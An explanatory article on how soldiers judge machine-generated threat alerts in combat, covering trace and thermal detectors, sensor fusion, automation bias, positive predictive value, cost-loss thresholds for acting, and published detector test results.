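# How soldiers handle machine-generated threat alerts that are probably irrelevant during combat

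## What a threat alert is and how an operator can misjudge it

A threat alert is a machine's signal that something nearby may be dangerous. Soldiers get alerts from thermal cameras, radars, radio receivers tuned to drones, and chemical detectors that pick up traces of explosives. Increasingly, they also get them from software that combines data from several sensors and writes a message. An alert can be a single beep or one line in a long text. In combat, most alerts call for no action when they arrive, because what the sensor is designed to detect is absent or harmless, or because the soldier has something more urgent to deal with. The operator still has to decide which alerts to set aside, often within seconds, and can err by following a wrong alert or dismissing a correct one.

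Most of this information now reaches troops by radio, tablet or pocket device, though companies are developing wearable displays for it. One contractor has delivered 70 prototype smart glasses to the US Army, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). Another is developing a forearm screen that would show sensor data and suggested decisions, but it had no working prototype when Military Times' *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (2026) appeared.

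Consider an invented patrol in a village street. A soldier has just wiped a cloth over the door handle of a parked pickup and put the cloth into a portable explosives detector when rifle fire starts from a roof at the far end. The patrol drops behind a low wall some twenty metres from the pickup. The detector alarms. At almost the same moment a small drone overhead picks up a warm shape behind a courtyard wall to the left. Software on the patrol leader's tablet joins the two alerts into one threat report, a message that describes a possible threat to a human reader: possible vehicle bomb, possible gunman in ambush, confidence high. (The drone has to be overhead. As the camera maker FLIR explains in *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Walls*, a thermal camera pointed at a wall senses the heat of the wall's surface and nothing behind it.)

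### From sensor reading to threat report

The patrol's detector uses ion mobility spectrometry, which identifies a compound by how fast its charged molecules travel. *IMS-based Trace Explosives Detectors for First Responders* (Verkouteren, Gillen and colleagues, 2005) describes the process. A heater turns the particles on the cloth into vapour. A small radioactive source gives the molecules an electric charge, and an electric field draws them down a tube, commonly in under 15 milliseconds. Each compound produces peaks at characteristic times. For RDX, which is used in the plastic explosive C-4, the software measures the height of any peak within a narrow time window and uses that height as the score. If the score passes a threshold, the alarm goes off and the display names the explosive.

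The instrument cannot determine how much explosive is in the vehicle or when the residue got there, because nothing on the cloth shows either. Most of these instruments alarm reliably at 3 nanograms, and a single particle of RDX 50 micrometres across weighs about 100 nanograms. The alarm could therefore come from a bomb under the seat or from residue left by a driver who once helped to unload ammunition.

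The threshold then reduces the reading to alarm or no alarm, which discards most of what the instrument measured. The National Research Council's *Existing and Potential Standoff Explosives Detection Techniques* (2004) illustrates the choice of threshold with made-up readings that average 10 for harmless objects and 15 for objects with explosives, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. With the cutoff at 12, the detector alarms on about 98% of the objects with explosives (its detection probability) and about 9% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm probability). With the cutoff at 14, false alarms fall to about 0.4%, but the detector misses a quarter of the objects with explosives. The soldier seldom chooses the cutoff. The system's designer typically sets the balance, as Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) point out in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, and Verkouteren and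 colleagues describe the preset levels on trace detectors as somewhat arbitrary.

Two alarms from the same detector can differ greatly in how strongly they indicate explosives. On the council's numbers, with the cutoff at 12, a reading of 12.1 is about 2.4 times as probable from a harmless object as from one with explosives, while a reading of 16 is some 2,400 times as probable from an object with explosives as from a harmless one. Both readings produce the same beep, so a soldier who knows only that the alarm went off has to treat each as an average alarm, which on these figures is about eleven times as probable with explosives as without. The instrument also generates a full spectrum, and a trained user could learn more from it, including whether there are signs that another chemical is masking an explosive. But under the basic requirements that Verkouteren and colleagues list, the user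 is not expected to interpret the spectrum.

The system reduces the warm shape in much the same way. The camera measures differences in temperature, software scores how closely the warm patch resembles a person, and a box appears on the screen if the score is high enough. Body heat does not show whether the person is a gunman or a farmer sheltering from the gunfire.

The system then combines the two alerts, which engineers call fusion. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of it. A system can combine the raw data, the features that each sensor extracts from its data, or only each sensor's finished decision. Combining raw data preserves the most information, but transmission power and bandwidth are scarce, so designers usually prefer sensors that send decisions. *Deterministic Bayesian Information Fusion and the Analysis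 of its Performance* (2013) gives a worked example in which the expected loss from error rises from about 0.36 when the sensors pass on graded values to about 0.44 when they pass on only their decisions.

A worse problem with the patrol's report is that the two sensors observed different things. The detector sampled a pickup and the camera looked into a courtyard, whereas in the basic model in Abdelkader and colleagues' survey, all the sensors observe the same phenomenon. If both had examined the pickup by independent means, agreement between them would have been strong evidence. Disagreement would have been hard to resolve, and the National Research Council names one positive and one negative sensor as a significant challenge for any combined system. Because the sensors examined different things, neither alert supports the other, and software that treats them as two signs of one ambush assigns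 a "high" confidence that no sensor reading justifies.

The last step is the wording. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a human a recommendation to accept or reject. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe systems that merge intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and its sources. They object that such software combines many analytical steps into one recommendation, and so shapes the decision before the human is involved. In the patrol's case, "possible vehicle bomb" is already an inference from a compound the detector found on a door handle. The name of the compound, the height of the peak and the time of the swipe may all be one tap away on the tablet, but a leader under rifle fire is unlikely to open them. Some machine-written products at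 least carry a label. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency marks its own as "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and the agency's Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said that no human hands take part in producing them, Breaking Defense reported.

### Alerts that are true and still do not matter

A false alarm is an alert when the thing the sensor looks for is absent. For example, a trace detector will alarm on some perfumes and hand creams because they contain chemicals with the same travel time as an explosive. A nuisance alarm is correct about what the sensor found, but there is no threat. Verkouteren and colleagues give the examples of two bomb ingredients with ordinary uses, ammonium nitrate as a fertiliser and nitroglycerin as a heart medicine. They add that a nuisance alarm need not mean the instrument is faulty, since a device that only identifies compounds cannot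 determine why somebody has them.

An irrelevant alert, true or false, is one that should not change what the operator does now. Relevance depends more on the operator's situation than on the sensor. Suppose the pickup holds a bomb, but the patrol already has solid cover from it and cannot move without crossing the rifleman's line of fire. The alert is true, but the right action for the next two minutes is the same as if the detector had not gone off. The alert will matter a great deal once the shooting stops and somebody wants to walk past the pickup.

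Sources use these terms differently, which affects the numbers. In the National Research Council's measure of a whole system's effectiveness, "false alarms" can include both sensor errors and detections of explosives that are legitimately present, such as those in a munitions delivery at a military checkpoint. A false-alarm figure that includes both is not comparable with one that counts only sensor errors.

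Combat produces many true but unimportant alerts because it surrounds sensors with the things they are built to detect. Soldiers handle ammunition and explosives, and the residue gets onto gloves, vehicles and door handles. The council warns that on a battlefield this residue can set off trace detectors so often that trace detection becomes unusable. Engines, animals, cooking fires and frightened civilians show up on thermal cameras. Drone detectors also pick up friendly aircraft. DSIAC's *What is an acoustic drone detection system*, from a US defence information centre, describes telling enemy drones from friendly ones as a main difficulty for detectors that work by sound.

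### What the operator can do about an alert

The patrol leader has five options for each alert, and they are not equally available for both.

| Choice | The trace on the pickup | The warm shape behind the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Keep fighting the rifleman on the roof | Keep fighting the rifleman on the roof |
| Note for later | Mark the pickup and keep people away from it after the fight | Have one soldier glance at the courtyard gate now and then |
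| Check | Use the drone to look into the truck bed | Bring the drone lower and look for a weapon |
| Take cover or stop | Move farther away or behind something thicker | Put a wall between the patrol and the courtyard |
| Fire | Hardly ever an answer to a chemical trace | Shoot into the courtyard or call in fire on it |

Soldiers may act on an alert by taking cover or by firing, and a mistake has very different consequences in each case. A protective alert is a signal to hide, stop or move away. For example, Mezha's *Pocket Radio Intelligence* describes the pocket drone detectors that Ukrainian troops carry, many with a single on/off button, which give a soldier a few seconds to find cover. A soldier who dives into a ditch when there is no drone loses a little time, but one who stays standing when there is a drone may die, so it makes sense to take cover even if the detector is often wrong.

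Much of this reverses when an alert calls for force. Firing on a wrong alert can kill a civilian or a fellow soldier, which cannot be undone. Holding fire is dangerous too, because the shape in the courtyard may be a second gunman about to shoot. But the soldier can often do something in between, such as watching the gate or getting out of the line of fire. Force also requires more than detection, and a warm shape is only a detection. UK government definitions for explosives screening distinguish detection from identification, the positive confirmation of a specific threat.

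Many alerts can serve both purposes. Defense One (2023) describes a Ukrainian drone-detection system that helps troops decide whether to fight or hide, and can also indicate where a drone came from so that they can target its operators. If the drone turns out to be friendly, hiding from it wastes a few minutes, but firing at its point of origin may kill pilots on their own side. Taking cover can also be dangerous. To get clear of the pickup, the patrol has to run across a street that a rifleman is watching, when the alert may have been caused by a smear of old residue.

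### Names for the misjudgements

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant. It leads to two kinds of error, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) define in *What is Human in Judgment*. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert. For example, the leader orders fire into the courtyard because the tablet showed a gunman, but the person there was a farmer. An omission error is failing to act because no alert came. For example, nobody watches the alley behind the patrol because the drone has flagged nothing there, and a gunman walks out of it.

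Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin at one point define it more loosely, as rejecting automated recommendations in favour of one's own judgement. That definition is too broad for combat, because it would include every leader who sensibly sets an alert aside. They are right, though, to separate aversion from automation bias, since a soldier may have neither. Both faults have led to deaths in war, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a case of each from American air defence.

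Two other terms, compliance and reliance, describe behaviour without judging it. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* defines compliance as responding when the machine gives an alert, and reliance as staying at ease when it is silent. A soldier can comply without relying, by ducking at every beep of a drone detector and still scanning the sky between beeps. Scanning is sensible because detectors of this type cannot pick up a drone that its pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

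Repeated alerts change these habits. The cry-wolf effect is a slower or missing response to alerts after many false ones, which Meyer would call a loss of compliance. Alarm fatigue is reduced responsiveness caused by the number of alerts, whether or not they are false. In a place full of explosive residue, a detector could be right every time and still cause alarm fatigue, which a more accurate sensor would not reduce.

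### When ignoring an alert is a bias

Ignoring an alert can be the right decision if the alert is probably wrong, if it is correct but doesn't change the best action, or if checking it could expose soldiers to more danger than the check could prevent. Alerts are often wrong where real threats are rare, because rarity lowers the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that turn out to be real threats).

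The outcome alone does not show whether a decision was biased. If the leader weighs the trace against the risk of the open street, stays put, and the pickup then explodes, the decision may still have been the best one given what the leader knew. Similarly, someone may follow a usually accurate system, see nothing that contradicts it, and turn out to be wrong. That person has made a commission error in the literal sense but has not necessarily shown automation bias.

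Researchers therefore look at whether people change their judgement after seeing the machine's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a proposal to measure automation bias by counting the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then accepts a wrong machine output. The opposite error, keeping a wrong first judgement despite correct advice, would indicate aversion. This is a cleaner measure than counting accidents, but a single case still proves little, because a person whose machine is right more often than they are should usually defer to it and will sometimes give up a correct answer by doing so. Bias shows only over many decisions, when people defer more or less often than the machine's record and the other evidence justify.

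Hardly anyone in the field records a first judgement, so judging whether a leader was right to dismiss an alert depends more on the leader's reasons. Suppose the patrol's detector went off all week at the base gate, where everybody's gloves carried residue. The leader uses that history properly by dismissing the pickup alarm because this street has seen the same heavy fighting. But suppose the patrol is in a village where nobody has fired a shot for months, and the leader dismisses the alarm out of habit and sends two soldiers to shelter behind the pickup. The leader is then relying on experience from the gate that does not apply in the village.

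## Why most alerts are wrong when threats are rare, and when to act on one anyway

Most of a detector's alarms can be wrong even if it classifies 90% of threats and 95% of harmless objects correctly. This happens when harmless objects greatly outnumber threats. With 100 threats and 10,000 harmless objects, the detector would raise 90 correct alarms and 500 false ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds have this problem. An alarm that is probably wrong can still deserve a response if the threat is deadly and responding has little downside.

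### From the detector's accuracy to the chance of a threat

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) uses the example of a hypothetical scanner that checks air cargo for explosives. The scanner examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain a threat.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No threat | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Total | 590 | 9,510 | 10,100 |

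Developers usually quote figures from the rows. The detection probability is 90 of the 100 threats, or 90%, and the false-alarm probability is 500 of the 10,000 harmless items, or 5%. The operator, however, experiences the alarm column. Only 90 of those 590 alarms are real, so the positive predictive value is 15%. (The article's printed equations contain misprints, including a false-alarm probability of 0.50. Cazares's 2015 draft has the correct 0.05.)

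The 15% depends on prevalence, the share of all examined items that are real threats, which here is just under 1%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how. The chance that a random item is a threat and sets off the alarm is the detection probability times the prevalence. The chance that it is harmless and sets off the alarm is the false-alarm probability times the share of harmless items. Those two cases make up all the alarms, so:

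positive predictive value = (detection probability × prevalence) ÷ [(detection probability × prevalence) + (false-alarm probability × (1 − prevalence))]

For the cargo scanner this is 0.0089 ÷ (0.0089 + 0.0495), or 15%. The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of a threat are 1 to 100. An alarm is 18 times as likely from a threat as from a harmless item (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18. The new odds are 18 to 100, or 18 in 118, which is again 15%.

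If battlefield residue raises the false-alarm probability from 5% to 30%, the scanner still finds 90 of the 100 threats, but it also alarms on 3,000 harmless items, and only about 3% of its alarms are real. Each alarm is about one-fifth as likely to be real as before, even though the scanner is just as good at finding explosives. The 30% is an assumption, and only tests can show how much residue affects a given instrument.

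The prevalence of threats matters just as much. Cazares suggests that testers can save money by making half the test items threats and then recalculating the predictive value for realistic conditions. About 95% of this scanner's alarms would be real in such a test, but fewer than 2% would be real where one item in a thousand is a threat. A soldier who learned to use a detector on a training lane full of planted explosives could therefore greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm on a village street is real.

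Even a much better sensor would give many false alarms when threats are rare. For even half of the cargo scanner's alarms to be real at the same threat prevalence, its makers would have to cut the false-alarm probability from 5% to 0.9% without losing any detections.

A detector's silence is more trustworthy when threats are rare. Of the 9,510 items that set off no alarm, only 10 are threats, or about one in 950. If half of all items were threats, almost one in ten of the items that set off no alarm would be a threat. So the same detector can warrant little compliance with its alarms and heavy reliance on its silence where threats are rare, and the reverse where they are common.

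People often confuse a test's accuracy with the chance that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast-cancer screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet even physicians mistakenly put the figure at 80%. A patrol leader who hears that a detector is "90% accurate" can make the same mistake and conclude that a flagged pickup is 90% likely to hold a bomb.

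### When a 15% chance is enough

Whether to act on an alert depends on the possible losses as well as the probability that the alert is real. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which Richardson derives in *Predictability and economic value*. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, L the loss that acting would prevent if it is, and c the loss from acting itself. Someone who acts loses c every time, while someone who does nothing loses L only when the threat is real, which averages p × L. So acting is better if p × L exceeds c or, equivalently, if p exceeds c ÷ L.

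If L is 10 units for the 15% alarm, the expected loss from ignoring it, p × L, is 1.5 units. On a quiet road, moving away from a suspicious vehicle takes a few minutes, a loss of say 1 unit, so the patrol should move. Under fire, moving means running across a street that a rifleman is watching. If that counts as a loss of 4 units, the patrol should stay where it is. Over the scanner's 590 alarms, always acting would lose 590 units on the quiet road and 2,360 under fire, while always ignoring them would lose 900 in either place. A leader who stays put under fire may therefore trust the detector as much as one who moves on the quiet road.

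It can make sense to respond to every alert even when most are false. Roulston and Smith illustrate this with Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 give up $60, while a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. They should therefore turn out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten alarms might then be false. In the story they give up after two or three false alarms, which is too early by this rule. Richardson cites a similar threshold for road crews, an estimate that gritting a winter road pays once the chance of ice passes 12.5%.

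L has to be the loss that acting would prevent, which can be much smaller than the damage the threat could do. L is close to zero for an irrelevant alert, such as one about a bomb when the patrol already has solid cover from it. If the patrol is crouching against the side of the pickup, L might be 100. Then p × L is 15, and the soldiers should run even under fire.

The rule needs to change when the action is shooting, because the harm done by acting then depends on whether the alert is real. Shooting at a farmer is much worse than shooting at a gunman. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with warnings of computer intrusions, uses a version that weighs false alarms and misses separately. It is worth acting when the probability that the alert is real is at least the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If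 killing the farmer is as bad as letting the gunman shoot, the threshold is 50%. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 67%. Rules of engagement may require a higher probability than either.

The two versions give the same threshold for taking cover as long as the loss from a miss excludes what the patrol would have lost by moving anyway. Under fire, the loss from a miss is then 10 − 4 = 6 units, and 4 ÷ (4 + 6) gives the same 40% threshold as 4 ÷ 10.

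### What a second look is worth

The leader can also check before deciding. Cazares adds a second, more complex scanner that examines only the 590 items that set off the first. It alarms on 108 of them, and 88 of those (81%) are threats. The improvement comes partly from the scanner itself and partly from the items it examines, 15% of which are threats, compared with 1% of the original cargo. However, the second scanner misses two threats that the first one caught, which brings the total missed to 12 out of 100.

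At 81%, acting is worthwhile even under fire, because it averts an expected loss of about 8 units (0.81 × 10) and itself loses 4. Without the check, the best policy under fire is to ignore all 590 alarms. With it, the patrol acts 108 times, losing 432 units, and averts 88 losses worth 880 units. The net gain is 448 units, or about 0.76 per alarm checked. If a check loses more than that, the patrol does better to ignore the first alarm. A drone already overhead might look into the truck bed for a loss of less than 0.76 units. Sending a soldier across the street to look would probably lose far more, since moving the patrol across it loses 4. The time a check takes also counts as a loss if a bomb might go off in the meantime.

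On the quiet road, where the best policy without a check is to act on every alarm, the second scanner is worth about 0.78 units per alarm. Its value comes from sparing the patrol 480 unnecessary moves, which outweighs the two detections it loses.

Doctors face the same choice between ignoring, testing and treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities for making it. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, and treat without testing above the higher one. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result could change the decision. Suppose a check with Cazares's second scanner under fire adds a loss of 0.5 units. The patrol should then ignore alerts with less than about an 11% chance of being real, act at once on those above about 84%, and check the rest. The 15% alarm is slightly above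 the lower threshold, so the patrol should check it.

A second scan would not be worthwhile with residue everywhere. At a 3% chance of a real threat, a second alarm would raise the probability only to about 42%, barely above the 40% needed to act under fire. The scan would then be worth less than 0.02 units, which is less than the burden of almost any check. This calculation also assumes that residue does not set off the second scanner more often, which is doubtful if that scanner also detects traces.

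### When two alerts count as one

Two alarms are much stronger evidence than one only if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the patrol swabs the pickup's door handle again and tests the cloth in a second detector with the same 90% and 5% figures. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the second alarm would multiply the odds by another 18 and raise the chance of a bomb from 15% to 76%. But residue on the handle that set off the first detector will probably set off the second one too. If the second detector always repeated the first one's result, the chance would stay at 15%.

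Real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the first detector's false alarms come from residue that always sets off both instruments, and the other half are chance errors that the second repeats only 5% of the time. The second detector then alarms on about 53% of the harmless items that set off the first. It still alarms on 90% of the real threats, if its misses are independent. The second alarm is therefore 1.7 times as probable from a threat as from a harmless item, and it raises the chance of a bomb to about 24%. A leader who treated the alarms as independent would put that chance at 76% and run across the street under fire because of it.

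A good check therefore measures something different from what the first sensor measured. A look into the truck bed can reveal a bomb or an empty bed, and residue on the door handle does not affect the view. Cazares's second scanner works so well because, in her figures, it correctly clears 480 of the 500 harmless items that fooled the first. Repeating the first test would be unlikely to do that.

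Software can hide the fact that two alerts share a cause. A radio report from headquarters and a trace alarm on the tablet about the same pickup may look like two sources, but headquarters may have built its report from the patrol's own alarm. Similarly, a soldier may "confirm" a warm shape by looking at the same thermal image the software just scored. The soldier may notice details the software missed, but whatever blurred the image affects both judgments. Before counting a second alert as support, the leader needs to know where it came from and whether the same harmless cause could have produced both.

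### Why designers set the threshold low

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they assume that a miss costs more than a false alarm, according to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*. The best threshold depends on prevalence as well. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula. The detector should alarm when a reading is at least β times as probable from a threat as from a harmless object, where:

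β = (odds against a threat) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the National Research Council's made-up example, readings average 10 for harmless objects and 15 for objects with explosives. The odds are 100 to 1 against a threat. On the quiet road, where the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, β is about 11 and the best cutoff is 13.6. Under fire, the losses are 4 and 6, so β is about 67 and the cutoff rises to 14.4. If a designer instead plans for a huge bomb, with a loss of 1,000 units for a miss and 1 for moving away, the best cutoff falls to about 11.5. The detector then finds 99% of the threats but also alarms on 16% of harmless objects, so only about 6% of its alarms are real.

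Each of these settings makes sense given the harm a missed threat or a false alarm would do in that situation. But the manufacturer normally has to pick one, and the patrol can go from the quiet road to the firefight in seconds. A detector that displayed its reading, or a probability, would let the leader apply a different cutoff in each case.

A fixed target for false alarms has the same weakness. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that warn when an AI-controlled robot is about to fail at a task. Developers tuned one monitor to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, and it caught 88% of failures in one set of tests. Given the downside of intervening and how late the alarms came, acting on them would have done more good than harm only if the false-alarm rate had been about 1% or lower, but the actual rate was 7.25%. A detector that seems accurate can therefore make things worse if people act on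 every alarm.

Another argument for a higher threshold is that false alarms may make people stop responding to warnings, in which case a low threshold loses some of the detections it was meant to secure. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that people obey a larger share of warnings when the forecaster warns only at higher probabilities. In their simplest case, where protection costs almost nothing and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best warning threshold rises from near zero to 58%. But when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5% in their model, because few warnings remain to respond to. They also acknowledge that nobody knows much about how obedience really varies with the threshold. The model therefore can't determine the right threshold for soldiers, but it is a reason to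 study how they respond before choosing one.

### Human and machine as one detector

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an alarm and the person who responds to it as a single system of two detectors that receive noisy and partly overlapping information. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the pair. Each alarm takes up some of the operator's attention, so the best setting depends on how busy the operator is. A low threshold can work as a filter for a guard who has time to examine many doubtful alarms, but not for a patrol leader in a firefight. Wickens and Colcombe read the analysis as showing that the pair may outperform the human alone only when false alarms are fairly infrequent.

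Meyer and Kuchar argue that an alarm should lower the amount of other evidence the operator requires before acting, and that silence should raise it. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against a bomb and the threshold for moving under fire is 40%. Without a detector, the leader's own observations would have to favour a bomb by about 67 to 1 to justify moving. With a detector like Cazares's first scanner, 3.7 to 1 is enough after an alarm, but more than 600 to 1 is needed after silence. An alarm that is too weak to act on alone can therefore still be worth remembering. If the leader then notices that the pickup's rear axle is sagging, and sagging axles are four times as common on vehicles with bombs, the alarm and the axle together are just enough to justify the run.

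Pairing a human with a machine often improves detection only slightly. Meyer and Kuchar measure sensitivity as the distance between the average readings for threats and for harmless objects, in standard deviations. A human and an alarm that each score 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm scores 0.5 instead, the pair reaches 1.08, hardly better than the human alone, and if it scores 2, the pair reaches 2.06, hardly better than the alarm alone. These are the best possible results, and they assume that the operator gives the alarm exactly the right weight and has information that does not overlap with the alarm's. An operator who trusts a poor alarm too much does worse than they would unaided, and one who trusts a very good alarm too little does worse than the alarm alone.

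Alerts also help less when the person and the machine rely on overlapping information. *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997) reports an experiment in which people used an alarm to help them watch for abnormal states in a system. The person and alarm together became less sensitive as their information became more dependent on each other, and the alarm did not always do more good than harm. A leader who can also see the street is better placed to correct a wrong alert than one who can see only the tablet.

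### Where the arithmetic runs out in combat

Cazares points out that the false-alarm probability cannot be calculated for a device that scans a road for buried bombs, because a road, unlike air cargo, does not come in separate boxes that can be counted. The calculation needs the number of harmless places where the device correctly gave no alarm, and that number depends on whether a "place" is ten metres long or one centimetre. Testers instead count false alarms per hour or per kilometre.

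The predictive value can still be calculated after this change, because it depends only on the number of real and false alarms. Suppose a road has one bomb every 100 kilometres, and a device finds 90% of them and gives one false alarm per kilometre. Over a long enough drive, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real.

A low false-alarm percentage can still mean frequent false alarms when a system makes many judgments an hour. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that listens for hazards a driver cannot see. With the false-alarm limit set at 1%, 2% or 5% of the short stretches of sound it judges, the system gave 58, 107 or 262 false alarms per hour of driving with no hazard present. The test included only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so the lowest figure rests on about six alarms and is very rough. Even so, a 1% setting that interrupts a driver about once a minute would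 be hard to tolerate, and a soldier has less attention to spare.

Prevalence is harder to estimate. Cazares suggests using past records or intelligence tips, and notes that prevalence varies with time and place. A patrol will rarely have a good estimate, but a rough one may be enough. With the scanner's 90% and 5% and L at 10, an alarm justifies moving away on the quiet road if more than about one vehicle in 160 holds a bomb. Under fire, the threshold is one in 28. A leader who doesn't know whether the true figure is one in 300 or one in 1,000 can still see that both are too low to justify moving in either situation. If engineers have found bombs in two of the last ten vehicles on that street, the alarm justifies moving even under fire.

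The cost estimates are even rougher. Richardson lists two limits of the rule. Someone must quantify the consequences, and the rule assumes a user who cares only about the average over many decisions. A patrol that loses half its members can't average that loss over later decisions. A commander can allow for this by giving such a loss a larger L, but no measurement will determine how much larger it should be. The costs also change. When the rifleman on the roof withdraws, crossing the street may cost 1 unit instead of 4. The patrol should then move away from the pickup, even though the chance that it holds a bomb is still 15%.

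## What equipment tests show about explosive-trace and heat detectors

The detector figures in the cargo example are invented. Measured rates depend heavily on what the testers put in front of the sensor, so a rate from a railway station or a desert range can be badly wrong for a village street.

### How a trace detector matches a sample to its library

Someone who packs a bomb usually leaves particles of explosive on the outside of its container. *Solid-State Gas Sensors* describes these particles as micrometres across or smaller, too small to see but very sticky, so a porous cloth wiped over the surface picks them up. Some detectors draw in air instead, which works for explosives that evaporate readily, such as the homemade explosive TATP, but RDX gives off hardly any vapour.

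Cook (2006), in *Improving Ion Mobility Spectrometry Detection Methods for Trace Forensics*, describes how a 32-kilogram field instrument identifies what is on the cloth. The instrument releases a little of a chlorine compound to supply chloride ions, which attach to molecules of RDX and some other explosives. It also releases a reference chemical with a known travel time, which the software uses to correct its measurements. The software then looks for peaks near the travel times stored in its library. For TNT, a peak counts if it is within about 0.045 milliseconds of the stored time of about 12.6 milliseconds. For some explosives, the software must find more than one peak before it alarms.

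According to *Detection of Chemical Warfare Agents*, a study of the same technique, the measured speed of a given ion usually varies by about 2% in either direction. That tolerance is therefore a compromise, because a narrow window would miss real explosives and widening it admits other chemicals that travel at nearly the same speed. A reference chemical makes a narrower window possible, but some harmless chemicals will still fall inside it.

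The library also limits what the detector can find. Cook's instrument came without entries for TATP and HMTD, another homemade explosive, so Cook had to add settings from the manufacturer. If an explosive is missing from the library, the lack of an alarm is no evidence that the explosive is absent.

### What sets off a trace alarm when there is no bomb

Gunfire can set off a trace detector, as can fertiliser and chemicals similar to explosives. Many propellants contain nitroglycerin, which these detectors are built to find, and firing a gun leaves propellant residue on the shooter's hands. Crime Scene Investigator Network's *Organic Gunshot Residue Analysis for Potential Shooter Determination* notes that the particles can pass to clothing and to people nearby.

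A single fingerprint left by someone who has handled C-4 can contain enough explosive to set off most detectors. A microscope image from NIST, the US standards agency, shows one such print with three RDX particles large enough to do so.

Little is known about how common such traces are. Crapper, Green and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of explosive traces in public places with no military connection, and found that most acknowledged small samples and limited geographical coverage. These studies cannot be used to estimate the contamination rate on a street where soldiers have been firing for a week.

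### Trace detectors in the laboratory and in transit stations

Cook tested in a laboratory how easily other chemicals trigger false alarms in the instrument. The test used four commercial products, common in airports, that the FBI had picked out as likely to cause trouble. Cook withholds their names for security reasons. Forty swabs that carried only these products produced seven false alarms (17.5%), five from one product and two from another. Each swab held roughly half a milligram of product, a huge dose for an instrument that responds to nanograms. The 17.5% rate therefore applies to surfaces smeared with a product already suspected of causing false alarms, and the rate for ordinary door handles could be far lower.

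Cook then added a gas chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in a sample before they reach the drift tube, and all seven false alarms disappeared. But each sample took more than six minutes instead of 21 seconds, and the instrument needed 50 nanograms of the explosive PETN to alarm instead of 1. Cook suggests using the fast method for screening and the slow one for confirmation, which suits a checkpoint better than a patrol under fire. A negative result from the slower test also does not rule out a trace too small for it to detect.

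In another 100 swabs, Cook mixed an explosive with one of the products. The plain instrument named an explosive that was not there on 21 of them, but all 21 would have been correct warnings to a patrol, since every swab carried some explosive. The 11 swabs that set off no alarm are more worrying. The products weakened the explosive's signal in 8 of the 20 combinations, so grime on a door handle can hide a bomb's residue as well as imitate it. Some products also stayed in the instrument for 30 seconds to five minutes, which delayed the next test.

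*Test Procedures and Results*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, reports an older field trial of a portable detector in three US transit systems. In each of 156 tests, the team laid out nine clean bag handles or zips and one with a trace of explosive, then swabbed all ten. The detector alarmed correctly on 84%, 70% and 47% of the contaminated samples in the three systems, and gave false alarms on 0.6%, 1.0% and 1.8% of all samples. The combined results show that much of the fall in detections came from a change in what the team put on the samples.

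| On the sample | Samples | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's test stick | 15 | 0 (0%) |
| Semtex (a plastic explosive), 50 nanograms or more | 84 | 14 (17%) |
| Semtex, 10 nanograms | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Ammonium nitrate, 50 nanograms or more | 38 | 23 (61%) |

The manufacturer gave ten nanograms as the smallest amount the device could detect, and some of that amount probably never reached the handle or the swab. The detector missed most samples of ammonium nitrate, a common ingredient in homemade bombs, for a different reason. Cleaning agents, printer ink, diesel exhaust and fertiliser all contain nitrates, so the manufacturer had set the nitrate threshold at roughly 50 to 60 nanograms, which spares users many nuisance alarms.

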